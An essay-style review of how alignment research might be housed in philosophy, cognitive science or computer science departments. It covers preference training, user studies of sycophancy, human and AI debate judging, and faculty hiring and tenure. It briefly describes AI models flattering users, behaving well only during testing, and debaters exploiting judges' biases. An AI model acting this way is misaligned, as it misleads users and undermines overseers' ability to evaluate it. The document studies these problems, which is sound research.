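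He recommends that researchers state their most important value assumptions and examine how these affect their results. He also wants ethicists and representative panels of citizens to question those assumptions. Finally, he wants more public funding for alignment research at universities, where he expects less commercial pressure than at AI companies.

Winsberg's *Managing Values in Science* (2025) gives a reason to doubt part of this plan. He argues that, in practice, neither ethicists nor the public can hand scientists a package of values to apply. If he is right, a philosopher might have to work alongside the experimenters as they make their choices, which is harder to arrange from a separate department. A 2026 Virginia Tech text with the same main title includes the argument that systematically matching scientists' judgements to democratically endorsed values would weaken science. That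 argument affects Dung less, because he wants public opinion to constrain researchers only modestly.

### Where preference training gets its idea of value

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the review that Dung calls for. The researchers started with four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology, such as whether it defined values, whether it treated them as fixed or changing, and whose values it referred to.

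They report that 79% of the papers did not define or describe values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values a model should follow. Yet 90% treated values as measurable. Of the papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system pursues the highest expected score.

Smart and colleagues trace this approach to economics. In a common form of preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a score r to the answers, often with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

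$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Inferring scores from raters' choices resembles revealed preference theory, which holds that observers can infer what people value from what they choose. The trained model resembles the economist's rational agent, who maximises expected utility.

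The method discards some information that a philosopher would want to keep. A 73% preference for A could mean that every rater was a little unsure, or that 73% of raters firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B, perhaps on moral grounds. The score is the same in both cases, but a developer might reasonably let users choose if raters disagree morally, and go with the average if they are only unsure.

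The percentages need some caution. The four starting papers all concern learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. The researchers report about 85% agreement, but the figures in their table average about 70%. Agreement was 75% on whether a paper defined values and only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed. The results on preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable because agreement was about 85% on each.

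Smart and colleagues also claim that anyone who uses this framework must believe that values are individual, rational and unchanging. That goes too far, because an engineer can use a score as a rough approximation without believing any of this. The evidence supports a claim about the technique better than one about its users' beliefs. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their procedure matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

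None of the six authors lists a philosophy department as an affiliation. Two work at Google Research and one at Google DeepMind, so people can evidently do this kind of work outside philosophy departments.

### When approval serves the user

One paper in the sample listed "sycophantic" alongside "helpful" and "concise" as preferences to optimise for. If alignment just means giving people what they prefer, it is hard to say what is wrong with sycophancy. Objecting to it requires an account of when a person's approval is a good guide to their interests.

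Dung's point about careful answers supplies part of one, since it shows how approval and benefit can differ. A philosopher could go further by asking how approval relates to the quality of an answer in each case. If a user wants a warmer tone in a wedding speech, their approval largely determines whether the answer is good, so the model is right to defer to them. But if a user approves of a flattering verdict on a business plan, their approval is not evidence that the business will survive, and deferring to it might cost them their savings.

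A model that gave people what they would want if they were fully informed would tell the business owner the bad news. It would also encourage someone who shares a poem written for her late mother and asks only for encouragement. She knows it is not a great poem, so more information would not change her request. Praising what is sincere in the poem would serve her, but a benchmark might record the praise as flattery. A good test would therefore need to separate questions that the user is entitled to settle from those on which the user can be wrong.

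Moral questions are harder to place. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an article by two of the group's philosophers, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, on three ways to align models: asking a crowd, training on human ratings, and giving the model written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives a model enough justification or political legitimacy to take a side. On their view, it would be hard to defend either agreeing with the user about a disputed moral question or correcting the user with the majority's answer.

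### Machine ethics and alignment

Some researchers have tried to build moral theories directly into machines. This field, machine ethics, overlaps with alignment but has closer ties to moral philosophy. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik explain that machine ethicists want a machine to make good moral decisions, while alignment researchers want it to behave as people intend or in line with values people share.

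Machine ethicists can write moral rules into a system, let it learn from examples and experience, or combine the two. One project translated Kant's ethics into formal logic. Another gave a learning agent a separate ethical objective in a small game about public civility. Written rules cannot cover every situation, and designers have limited control over what a system learns.

Moral philosophers also disagree about which theory is right. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say this is why alignment researchers tend to avoid moral theories and look for consensus. But consensus depends on whom researchers ask, and it changes over time. Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither machine ethics nor alignment research is closer to securing ethical behaviour from machines, and that both are needed for now. A philosophy department would probably recognise machine ethics as philosophy more easily than alignment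 research, so it might hire someone who works on Kantian machines when the university wanted someone who could study how chatbots learn from ratings.

### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, paid for a direct attempt to start alignment research within philosophy. It invited philosophers from various specialties to learn about AI safety, find unclear concepts in the field's literature and publish work that would guide technical research. Guest speakers included well-known philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan and Peter Railton, and AI researchers from Google DeepMind and Berkeley.

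CAIS says the fellows produced eighteen papers, on topics such as interpretability and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down). They also received $50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers and organised a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. By late October 2023 the programme's news page listed nine drafts and four journal articles. Two of the articles were in the interdisciplinary journal *AI & Society* and two were in philosophy journals. One of the latter was Jacqueline Harding's article on how to tell what a language model represents internally.

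In May 2023, William D'Alessandro posted a draft on whether an AI that follows strict moral rules would be safe, and in 2024 he published an article on the subject in *Philosophical Studies*. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's "Artificial Intelligence" (2025) surveys approaches to AI safety for *Philosophy Compass*, a journal that introduces philosophers to current research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper on the scope of AI safety is also by two former fellows.

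Such a programme can bring alignment research and teaching into a philosophy department without a new post, as it did at Rutgers University–Newark. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had been an assistant professor of philosophy there since 2019 and already taught a course on ethics and data science. He told the university in an interview that the fellowship had made him increasingly interested in the risks that AI systems pose to people. He has since designed a course on the philosophy of AI, which covers whether advanced systems threaten humanity.

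The fellowship is good evidence that philosophers can produce this research quickly when someone pays for their time, and that some philosophy journals will publish it. It is weaker evidence that philosophers would have taken up the subject unaided, because CAIS chose the fellows and its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-edited the special issue with Kirk-Giannini. Interest does extend beyond the programme. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has published a review (Nyrup 2026) of a full-length book on the subject, Travis LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*. Publications cannot show whether any engineer has changed a training method because of the fellows' papers.

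### Distance from working systems

Critics can fairly object that philosophers can't test their claims on a running system. A computer scientist can test whether a training method reduces sycophancy, but a philosopher who claims that a model should ignore a stranger's moral certainty can find out only whether other philosophers agree. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess.

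Philosophy journals can also be slow, since a paper may go through several rounds of revision or several journals before it appears. An argument about a particular training method may be out of date by then. The delay matters less for an argument about what helpfulness is, and philosophers can circulate drafts in the meantime, as the CAIS fellows did.

Distance from engineering is a more serious problem. Philosophers who misunderstand how a training method works can build a careful argument on a false premise, and referees who are also philosophers may not notice. A philosopher in a computer science department would have colleagues who could catch the mistake.

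Philosophers can reply that computer scientists have a matching weakness. If researchers start with a mistaken concept, they build it into the metric, and every later experiment repeats the mistake, however precise its measurements. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe two possible cases. The paper on Delphi, a model that predicts Americans' moral judgements, says it relies on John Rawls's theory of justice, but critics complained that it left out what Rawls meant by "justice". The paper on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests models in text-based scenarios, faced similar criticism for not justifying its definitions of harm and power-seeking. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the Delphi paper, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the MACHIAVELLI paper. The definitions may still be right, but their publication without justification suggests that technical reviewers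 may let an undefended concept through.

The reply works best where a philosopher's distinction would change the experiment. In research on sycophancy, one such distinction is between a wedding speech, where a model should follow the user closely, and a business plan, where it should hardly follow the user at all. Researchers could sort test items this way and give each group its own target score. They would still need people to agree on how to sort the items, and a way to find out whether the less flattering answers left users better off.

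## Cognitive science as the home: methods and accepted problems

Researchers have to run experiments on users to find out whether less flattering answers leave them better off, and cognitive scientists routinely run experiments on people. They also build mathematical models that predict people's judgements, and some now run psychological experiments on AI systems. Few universities have a cognitive science department, and psychologists dominate the field, so a psychology department might be the actual host.

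### Alignment problems about minds

The judgements that developers use to train models can be wrong in predictable ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Cognitive Science* agenda that raters have prior beliefs, limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Random errors mostly cancel out when a developer averages over many raters, but shared errors do not. If most raters mistake a confident tone for knowledge, the average will still favour confident-sounding answers even with ten times as many raters.

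Another problem is how people can oversee a system that knows more than they do. Debate, for instance, relies on a layperson noticing that one of two rival explanations of a physics result contradicts itself, even though they cannot check the result.

Cognitive scientists also study representations, the internal patterns that a person or a model uses to tell a bicycle from a giraffe. A model that groups things very differently from people might agree with them on familiar cases but disagree on new ones.

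Researchers can already publish and win grants on these problems. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting. AISI's Alignment Project offers up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Researchers at AISI describe the cognitive and social side of human judgement as "strikingly under-examined", though they are arguing for a research programme on it.

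### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or sided with the Reddit verdict. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

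The table gives the average rating in the sycophantic group minus the average in the other group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

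The effects were smaller in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. The 95% confidence interval there for willingness to make amends ran from −0.75 to −0.22, so the effect could be quite modest. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to these two ratings. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it still influenced them. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

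Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chat, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single exchange and did not check whether anyone later reconciled.

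Even so, the study's experiments measure how much a model's answer influences the user, which a benchmark score cannot show. SWAY measures influence in the other direction, from the user's opinion to the model. Four of the six authors worked in a computer science department, one in psychology and one in an institute for human-computer interaction. Researchers outside cognitive science departments can do such work, but it needs someone who can design an experiment on people.

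### What a rating measures

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more willing to return to their source. Developers train AI systems on ratings of this kind, which evidently reflect something other than benefit to the user. Computational models of judgement are a way to find out what that is.

Suppose raters choose between answers A and B, and care about both accuracy and agreement with their own views. A simple model of their choices adapts the Bradley–Terry formula, with two weighted differences in place of a single score:

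$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c \Delta_c + w_a \Delta_a)}}$$

Here Δ<sub>c</sub> is how much more accurate A is than B, Δ<sub>a</sub> is how much more A agrees with the rater than B does, and the two weights w set how much each difference counts. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and agreement a weight of 0.5, the rater will choose an answer that is one unit more accurate but three units lower in agreement about 38% of the time. Researchers can estimate the weights by showing raters many pairs in which accuracy and agreement vary independently. A developer could then, in principle, remove the part of the score that comes from agreement.

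A model of raters' choices can predict them without explaining them. Raters might favor answers that agree with their views because they enjoy agreement, or because they believe their own view and so think an answer that shares it is more accurate. Either reason would produce the same choices, but an experimenter could separate them by giving half the raters a trustworthy account of the facts before they choose. If the preference for agreement falls sharply in that group, mistaken belief was probably the main cause, and better-informed raters would help. If it barely changes, the developer may need to ask raters a different question.

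One-off ratings also miss how people change as they use a system. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly, runs into errors, starts to demand explanations, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. They propose scoring the whole sequence of actions by the person and the system. An assistant that admits it is unsure may annoy the programmer in the moment but still lead to better code.

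Chen and colleagues draw on cognitive models of trust, in which people update their trust with each encounter. In experiments with human partners, people usually kept relying on a capable partner who made occasional mistakes, but quickly stopped once they suspected deception. Chen and colleagues argue for a research programme but haven't trained a system this way, so they don't yet have evidence that it works.

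### People as judges of debate

The proposal to recruit social scientists to study human overseers predates chatbots. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that debate might fail because of its judges. A good judge could follow arguments she would never have thought of, but a biased one might reward whichever debater played to her bias, and training would then produce debaters skilled at exploiting it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it, but nobody knew which side most people were on.

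"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, because language models of the time could not hold a real debate. It describes some informal trials. In one game, two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal a single pixel at the end, and the honest player usually won. Other trials were debates on theoretical computer science with lay judges. In the first, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

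Irving and Askell's plans for proper experiments were broader. They wanted to test debates between experts, and to see whether a few rounds of argument would stop people from rejecting job applicants with African American-sounding names. They also wanted to find or train unusually good judges, as earlier researchers had done with forecasters, and to see whether teams judged better than individuals. When they announced the paper, they said that OpenAI was starting the research and hiring social scientists for it.

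Other researchers later carried out part of this programme. The first all-human debates, in 2022, used reading-comprehension questions and one or two turns of argument. They did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results with skilled human debaters who could see a story that the judge could not. By 2024, AI systems could debate in place of humans, and 30 people judged their debates for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

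Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have since tested teams of judges too, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They list no earlier debate experiment on job applications and none that trained human judges, so those proposals probably remain untested.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge picked one of two specific statements, read a debate about them and picked again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of at most 100 words.

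Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The percentages fit a group of 92, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements. That group started with fewer errors to correct, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

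These are real gains, but random guessing would score 50%. A developer who trained a model on the verdicts of single judges would reward the false side in about two debates out of five. The researchers also claim that the benefit extended to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data don't support this claim.

### Behaviour and representations

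Debate and rating studies deal only with what people and models do. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a deep split between researchers who study models' behaviour and those who study their internal representations. Behavioural methods measure outputs directly and work on models whose weights are secret, but they can miss a model that behaves well only during testing. Researchers who look inside a model have a better chance of catching this, but a single artificial neuron may help represent several concepts, and a concept they identify may have little to do with how the model performs a task.

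Reis and La Cava want researchers to combine methods that fail in different ways. Their evidence for the split comes largely from remarks in other reviews, not from a count of collaborations like the one Roytburg and Miller made for safety and ethics. Combining methods seems sensible even if the split is milder than they suggest.

Cognitive scientists have long faced a similar choice between studying behaviour and studying the brain, and they have a method for comparing minds that store information in entirely different forms. In representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, people judge how different each pair of items is. Researchers then measure the distance between a model's internal activity for the same two items, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances:

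$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(d_{\text{people}}(i,j),\; d_{\text{model}}(i,j)\big)$$

With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs. If people and the model both place "bicycle" near "unicycle" and far from "giraffe", and agree as closely on the other pairs, r will be high. The method compares only the pattern of distances, so it doesn't require a mapping between neurons and the model's numbers.

A high correlation shows that a model and a group of people sort these items alike, but not that the model uses those distinctions when it acts. A model could represent the difference between honest praise and flattery much as people do, and still flatter because training rewarded it. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. The correlation also depends on what people are asked to judge, since comparing items by shape gives different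 distances than comparing them by use.

Even the term "representational alignment" can cause confusion. Reis and La Cava use it for checking whether a model's internals match what developers expect and correcting them if they don't. Cognitive scientists generally use it for the degree of match between two systems' representations, whether or not anyone thinks the match desirable.

### Translating between fields

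*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that the main barrier to cooperation between disciplines is translating ideas from one to another. It gives two examples. Engineers who want to imitate human decision-making have no accurate formal description of how the brain does it. Scholars in the humanities can often see a moral hazard but struggle to describe it in terms that an engineer could build into a system.

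To a psychologist, trusting a partner means accepting some vulnerability, and it involves separate beliefs about the partner's competence, goodwill and integrity. An engineer who needs to measure trust might count how often users accept a system's suggestions. That count will rise if users come to trust the system, but also if they are too tired to check its suggestions.

McKinlay and colleagues did not measure how often each barrier came up, so "main" is their own judgement. One person coded the papers, all of which date from before December 2023. The database search covered only papers tagged as computer science, so it probably missed psychologists who write for other psychologists. Chen and colleagues heard a different complaint at a September 2025 workshop of 70 people, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The barrier participants named most often was the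 lack of a theory of how people and AI systems interact. People who apply to such a workshop have probably already got past the worst translation problems.

A cognitive science department should have an advantage here because psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers already work together in it. It can't supply a formal theory of human judgement, which nobody has yet, but its members are likely to notice when two colleagues mean different things by "representation".

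### Do the findings last?

Companies replace models faster than researchers can publish on them. Cheng and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 and published the journal article in March 2026. As part of the study, they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on Reddit disputes in which other users had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these disputes, but that figure is already a poor guide to current models.

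Irving and Askell anticipated the problem in 2019 and replied, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." The experiments on users largely support their view. In the imagined disputes, participants read fixed replies, so the results should apply to any model that writes similar ones. The extra months before publication were also useful, because the published article includes an experiment that the preprint lacked, on whether the human or AI label matters.

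But the reply is slightly overstated, because people's habits do change. Users who get bad advice from a flattering chatbot may learn to discount its praise, or come to depend on it. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment every few years to find out, which suits a tenured professor better than a company team with a product to release.

Results on debate are more likely to change as AI improves. Irving and Askell stressed that what matters is how judges do against the best possible debaters, and that human debaters might lose simply because they are bad at lying. Carro and colleagues used a capable model but did not train it to win. A debater trained to exploit judges' weaknesses could bring their accuracy back down, though an honest opponent with the same training could raise it.

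The other common objection is that findings about people may not hold for models. This isn't a problem for research on how human raters behave, but the objection is justified when developers save money by using a model as the judge instead of a person. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the models that Carro and colleagues tested did not show gains comparable to people's.

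The researchers also ran the experiment on models, but this brought other difficulties. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before reading any of the debate, so they had far fewer mistakes to correct than the human judges. The researchers therefore also used several techniques to simulate false beliefs in models. However, a model instructed to believe something may treat the belief as an order to follow, unlike a person who is mistaken. When such a judge doesn't change its answer, an experimenter can't easily tell whether it is resistant to persuasion or just following the instruction.

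Whatever the subject, experimenters can score a judge only on questions whose answers they already know, while developers would most need debate for questions that nobody can answer. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions that researchers can check and moving gradually to harder ones, in the hope that good judgement carries over from one subject to another. Psychologists can test now whether it does.

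## How hiring and tenure rules select alignment researchers

In the United States, an alignment researcher's path to tenure starts with an approved faculty line and ends with a tenure vote, usually about six years after the appointment. A candidate can fail because the work is weak, but also because the people judging it don't regard it as part of their own subject.

### The line and the advertisement

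A department usually has to tell its dean which courses a new professor would teach and what research gap they would fill. A computer science chair might point to crowded machine learning courses, a philosophy chair to students who want a course on AI, and a psychology chair to the lack of a teacher for computational modelling. Someone outside alignment could meet any of these needs, so a department could get the position approved with alignment in mind and still hire someone else.

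Computer science advertises the most AI posts by a wide margin. In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2024) counted 865 tenure-track positions at 423 institutions. AI, data mining and machine learning made up 21% of them, the highest share in the ten years of the series, and security made up 18%. Universities with doctoral programmes most often sought AI, while colleges without them most often sought security. Wills warns that advertised searches do not translate directly into hires.

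The market has since shrunk. Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* lists 588 positions at 311 institutions for 2026, with 29% in AI, data mining or machine learning. The article doesn't name its source, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are comparable with Wills's, the number of AI posts fell slightly, from about 182 to about 171, while their share rose to a record. The article also claims that nearly half of all posts were in AI-related fields, which is true only if security counts as AI.

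In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, used a language model to search thirteen years of advertisements on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for academic philosophy posts, for AI and related terms. The share that mentioned such a term rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. In every complete year since 2016, at least as many of the advertisements that mention AI have been for tenure-track posts as for fixed-term ones, which suggests that departments expect the interest to last.

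Lassiter checked samples by hand and estimates that the figure for any one year could be off by 10 to 15%, so the true share for 2025 was probably between 14% and 18%. His original search terms left out "algorithmic fairness", "explainability" and "trustworthy AI", though a later search recovered some of the missing posts. The share can also rise because other hiring falls, which Lassiter thinks partly explains an earlier peak in 2020. One reader, commenting on Lassiter's analysis at the philosophy site Daily Nous, urged job-seekers to publish something on AI so they could claim it as a specialism, and to return to their own interests once hired. A department that advertises for AI may therefore hire someone who plans to stop working on it.

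Neither series covers psychology or cognitive science, and neither counts alignment separately. A post in medical imaging would count as AI in the first, and one on machine consciousness would count in the second.

The wording of an advertisement matters because the committee will compare applicants with it. The University of Georgia's *hiring tenure track assistant professor positions* lists one computer science post with an emphasis on "AI Security" and another with an emphasis on system security. Someone who studies how attackers get past a model's safety training might fit the AI post quite well, but someone who studies human oversight probably would not. Boston University's *Faculty Positions* lists an endowed chair of artificial intelligence and an assistant professorship in human-centred data science and AI for 2026–27, both in its Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences. The assistant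 professorship looks like a plausible home for research on raters or judges.

None of these titles includes "alignment" or "AI safety". Carnegie Mellon University did advertise a "Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety", listed on Academic Jobs with a closing date in November 2025, but a postdoctoral post is temporary and has no prospect of tenure. Alignment researchers who apply for any of the faculty posts have to present their work as security, human-centred AI or simply AI, which gives them a reason to do more work that fits that description.

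Philosophy job advertisements state an area of specialisation, in which the candidate must do research, and often an area of competence, which the candidate must be able to teach. One postdoctoral advertisement on PhilJobs specifies "Philosophy of AI or a neighbouring area" and gives philosophy of mind and philosophy of language as examples. A philosopher of language with no publications on AI could reasonably apply.

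### The shortlist

A search committee may have to choose a handful of people to invite to campus from a hundred or more applicants. Few of its members will work on an applicant's exact subject, so they rely on signs of quality they know how to read.

Computer science departments judge researchers mainly by their papers at selective conferences. The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, and universities use its guidance when they evaluate computer scientists. A short CRA document, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), ranks conference papers as equal or preferable to journal articles and notes that conferences can accept fewer than 20% of submissions. It adds that publication norms differ within the field, so a student in some areas may publish several papers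 a year, while a student in others publishes two or three in a whole doctorate.

The CRA's longer advice suits alignment research better than a simple count of papers would. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) recognises four kinds of contribution. An engineering contribution uses a computational artefact to achieve something previously impossible, and an empirical one demonstrates a phenomenon through observation, experiment or data analysis. A methodological contribution improves how researchers work, and a theoretical one offers new insights, frameworks, models or theories. An experiment on how people judge debates would qualify as empirical, and an analysis of what "sycophancy" should mean could qualify as theoretical. But departments can ignore this advice, and it doesn't explain how a committee of engineers can recognise a good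 conceptual analysis.

Computer science committees also look for evidence that a candidate can raise money and run a research group. In *Faculty Positions*, an advertisement for autumn 2026, the computer science department at Texas Christian University seeks people who can "lead impactful scholarship, secure external funding, and actively mentor students at all levels". The same expectation is common in psychology, where a new professor needs money for a laboratory and participants.

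Philosophy committees usually care much less about grants. They want articles in respected journals, preferably with the candidate as sole author, because they are hiring for the ability to build and defend an argument. Joint papers count, but the committee may wonder who had the idea. Applicants also send a writing sample, often a full article, which committee members read closely. This gives a philosopher with one excellent paper a better chance than a computer scientist with one.

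Psychology and cognitive science committees tend to look for a programme of experiments in which each study answers a question left open by the last. They judge the quality of the design, including the sample size and whether the researcher committed to an analysis in advance. Journal articles usually count for more than conference papers, though computational cognitive scientists often publish in both. Some departments also ask candidates how they make their research open and reproducible, as LMU Munich's psychology department has done with applicants for a professorship.

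Previous employment matters too. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, a survey of North American computing departments for 2025, reports that 38% of new assistant professors came from recent postdoctoral posts, 34% from other universities and only 17% straight from a doctorate. Recruits from industry mainly took posts off the tenure track. This suggests that alignment researchers at AI companies may find it hard to get a professorship, although the survey doesn't show how many people from industry applied for one.

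### The job talk and the offer

Shortlisted candidates visit the department and give a talk of about an hour, and what the audience tests depends on the field. Computer scientists may ask whether a method would still work on a larger model, or why the candidate left out an obvious comparison. Philosophers often spend as long on questions as on the talk, and watch how the candidate handles a serious objection to the main argument. Psychologists look for another explanation of the results and ask what experiment would rule it out.

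A talk on sycophancy could go badly in any of the three departments. Computer scientists may be left waiting for results if the candidate spends twenty minutes on what it means for an answer to serve a user, while philosophers shown only results for that long may ask why a lower score is better. Preparing a different talk for each audience helps, but the candidate's answers to questions will still show which literature they know best.

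Even when a department agrees on someone, it often fails to hire them. The departments in the CRA survey tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303. Across posts of all ranks, the most common reason they gave for a failed search was that candidates turned down their offers (46% of reasons), followed by finding no one who met their hiring goals (21%). The survey does not report where the candidates went. Departures to industry made up only 7.5% of reported faculty losses, so computing professors as a whole are not leaving for companies in large numbers. Alignment researchers may differ, since AI companies employ so many people to do the same work.

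### Outside letters and the tenure vote

Several years after the appointment, the department asks established researchers elsewhere for letters assessing the new professor's record. These letters matter a great deal because colleagues on campus may not know the specialism, and university-wide committees know it even less. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion.

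The choice of letter writers can decide a hiring or tenure case for someone who works between fields. If all five are machine learning professors, they will probably compare the candidate with other machine learning researchers and treat a philosophy article as time away from the job. If two are philosophers, each letter writer may praise the half of the record in their own field and say little about the rest. Amato and colleagues also urge universities to accept letters from researchers in industry and government laboratories. This matters for alignment because many of the people best able to judge a paper work at companies, but a letter from a company that funds the candidate's research would raise doubts about its independence.

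Departments state their tenure criteria in general terms. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* require an active research programme that extends beyond the dissertation. The department sends the college's tenure committee the CRA's short document so that historians and chemists on the committee know how to interpret a list of conference papers.

Computer scientists had to win recognition for their conference papers. In 1999 the Computing Research Association published *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which argues against relying on journal articles alone. *Justification of CS Unit Criteria*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, quotes several professional statements to defend the weight its computer scientists give to conferences. A field can evidently change what the rest of the university accepts as a publication, but computer science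 needed a national association, a series of memos and a long time to do it. Alignment researchers who want credit for work such as a careful forum post or a safety evaluation of a new model would face the same task with far fewer people.

The CRA has also tried to discourage evaluators from counting papers. Its 2015 report *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, which draws on interviews with more than 75 heads of computing units, recommended that committees concentrate on a small number of high-quality publications. Ten years later, Amato and colleagues reported that output had grown and that evaluators relied more on counting. They add that there may now be too many papers for some peers to read a candidate's work fully and critically.

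The document also acknowledges that interdisciplinary candidates may not meet the usual requirement of national and international prominence in a single discipline. Such a person might be well known in three communities without being a leader in any of them. The document suggests that departments accept leadership across several neighbouring communities as an alternative.

### Illustration: one record, three committees

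A hypothetical candidate has published six papers in five years, all on sycophancy. Four are conference papers on training methods, each with several co-authors, and she is first author of two. Another is a sole-authored article in a philosophy journal on when a model should defer to its user. The last, in a psychology journal, reports an experiment with 600 people on whether less flattering advice leads to better financial decisions.

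| Committee | Four conference papers | Philosophy article | Experiment on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The core of her case, though rivals may have eight or ten | A sign of breadth that few members can assess | A real empirical result, but slow to produce |
| Philosophy | Proof that she understands the systems, with little weight as philosophy | The core of her case, though rivals may have three or four | Useful background for her argument |
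| Psychology or cognitive science | Evidence of modelling skill | Interesting, but not evidence of research ability | A good start that does not yet amount to a programme |

She probably has the best chance in computer science, where at least four of her six papers clearly count. A philosophy department that had advertised for AI might rank her higher than one that needed someone to teach the history of ethics. Psychologists would want to know whether she designed the experiment herself and what she would run next.

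Even without any prejudice against her, each committee would compare her with people who spent the same five years on its own kind of work, and would find that she had produced less of it. If she takes the computer science post, she will know that her philosophy article took perhaps a year and barely helped, so the sensible choice before tenure is another conference paper. The department could therefore discourage her from working across fields even if it sincerely admired her range.

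### What happens to interdisciplinary researchers

Studies of other fields suggest that her problem is common. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko, examined almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. It measured how interdisciplinary the work was by the range of fields cited. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. A tenure committee sees the lower paper count immediately, while the citations may take years to accumulate.

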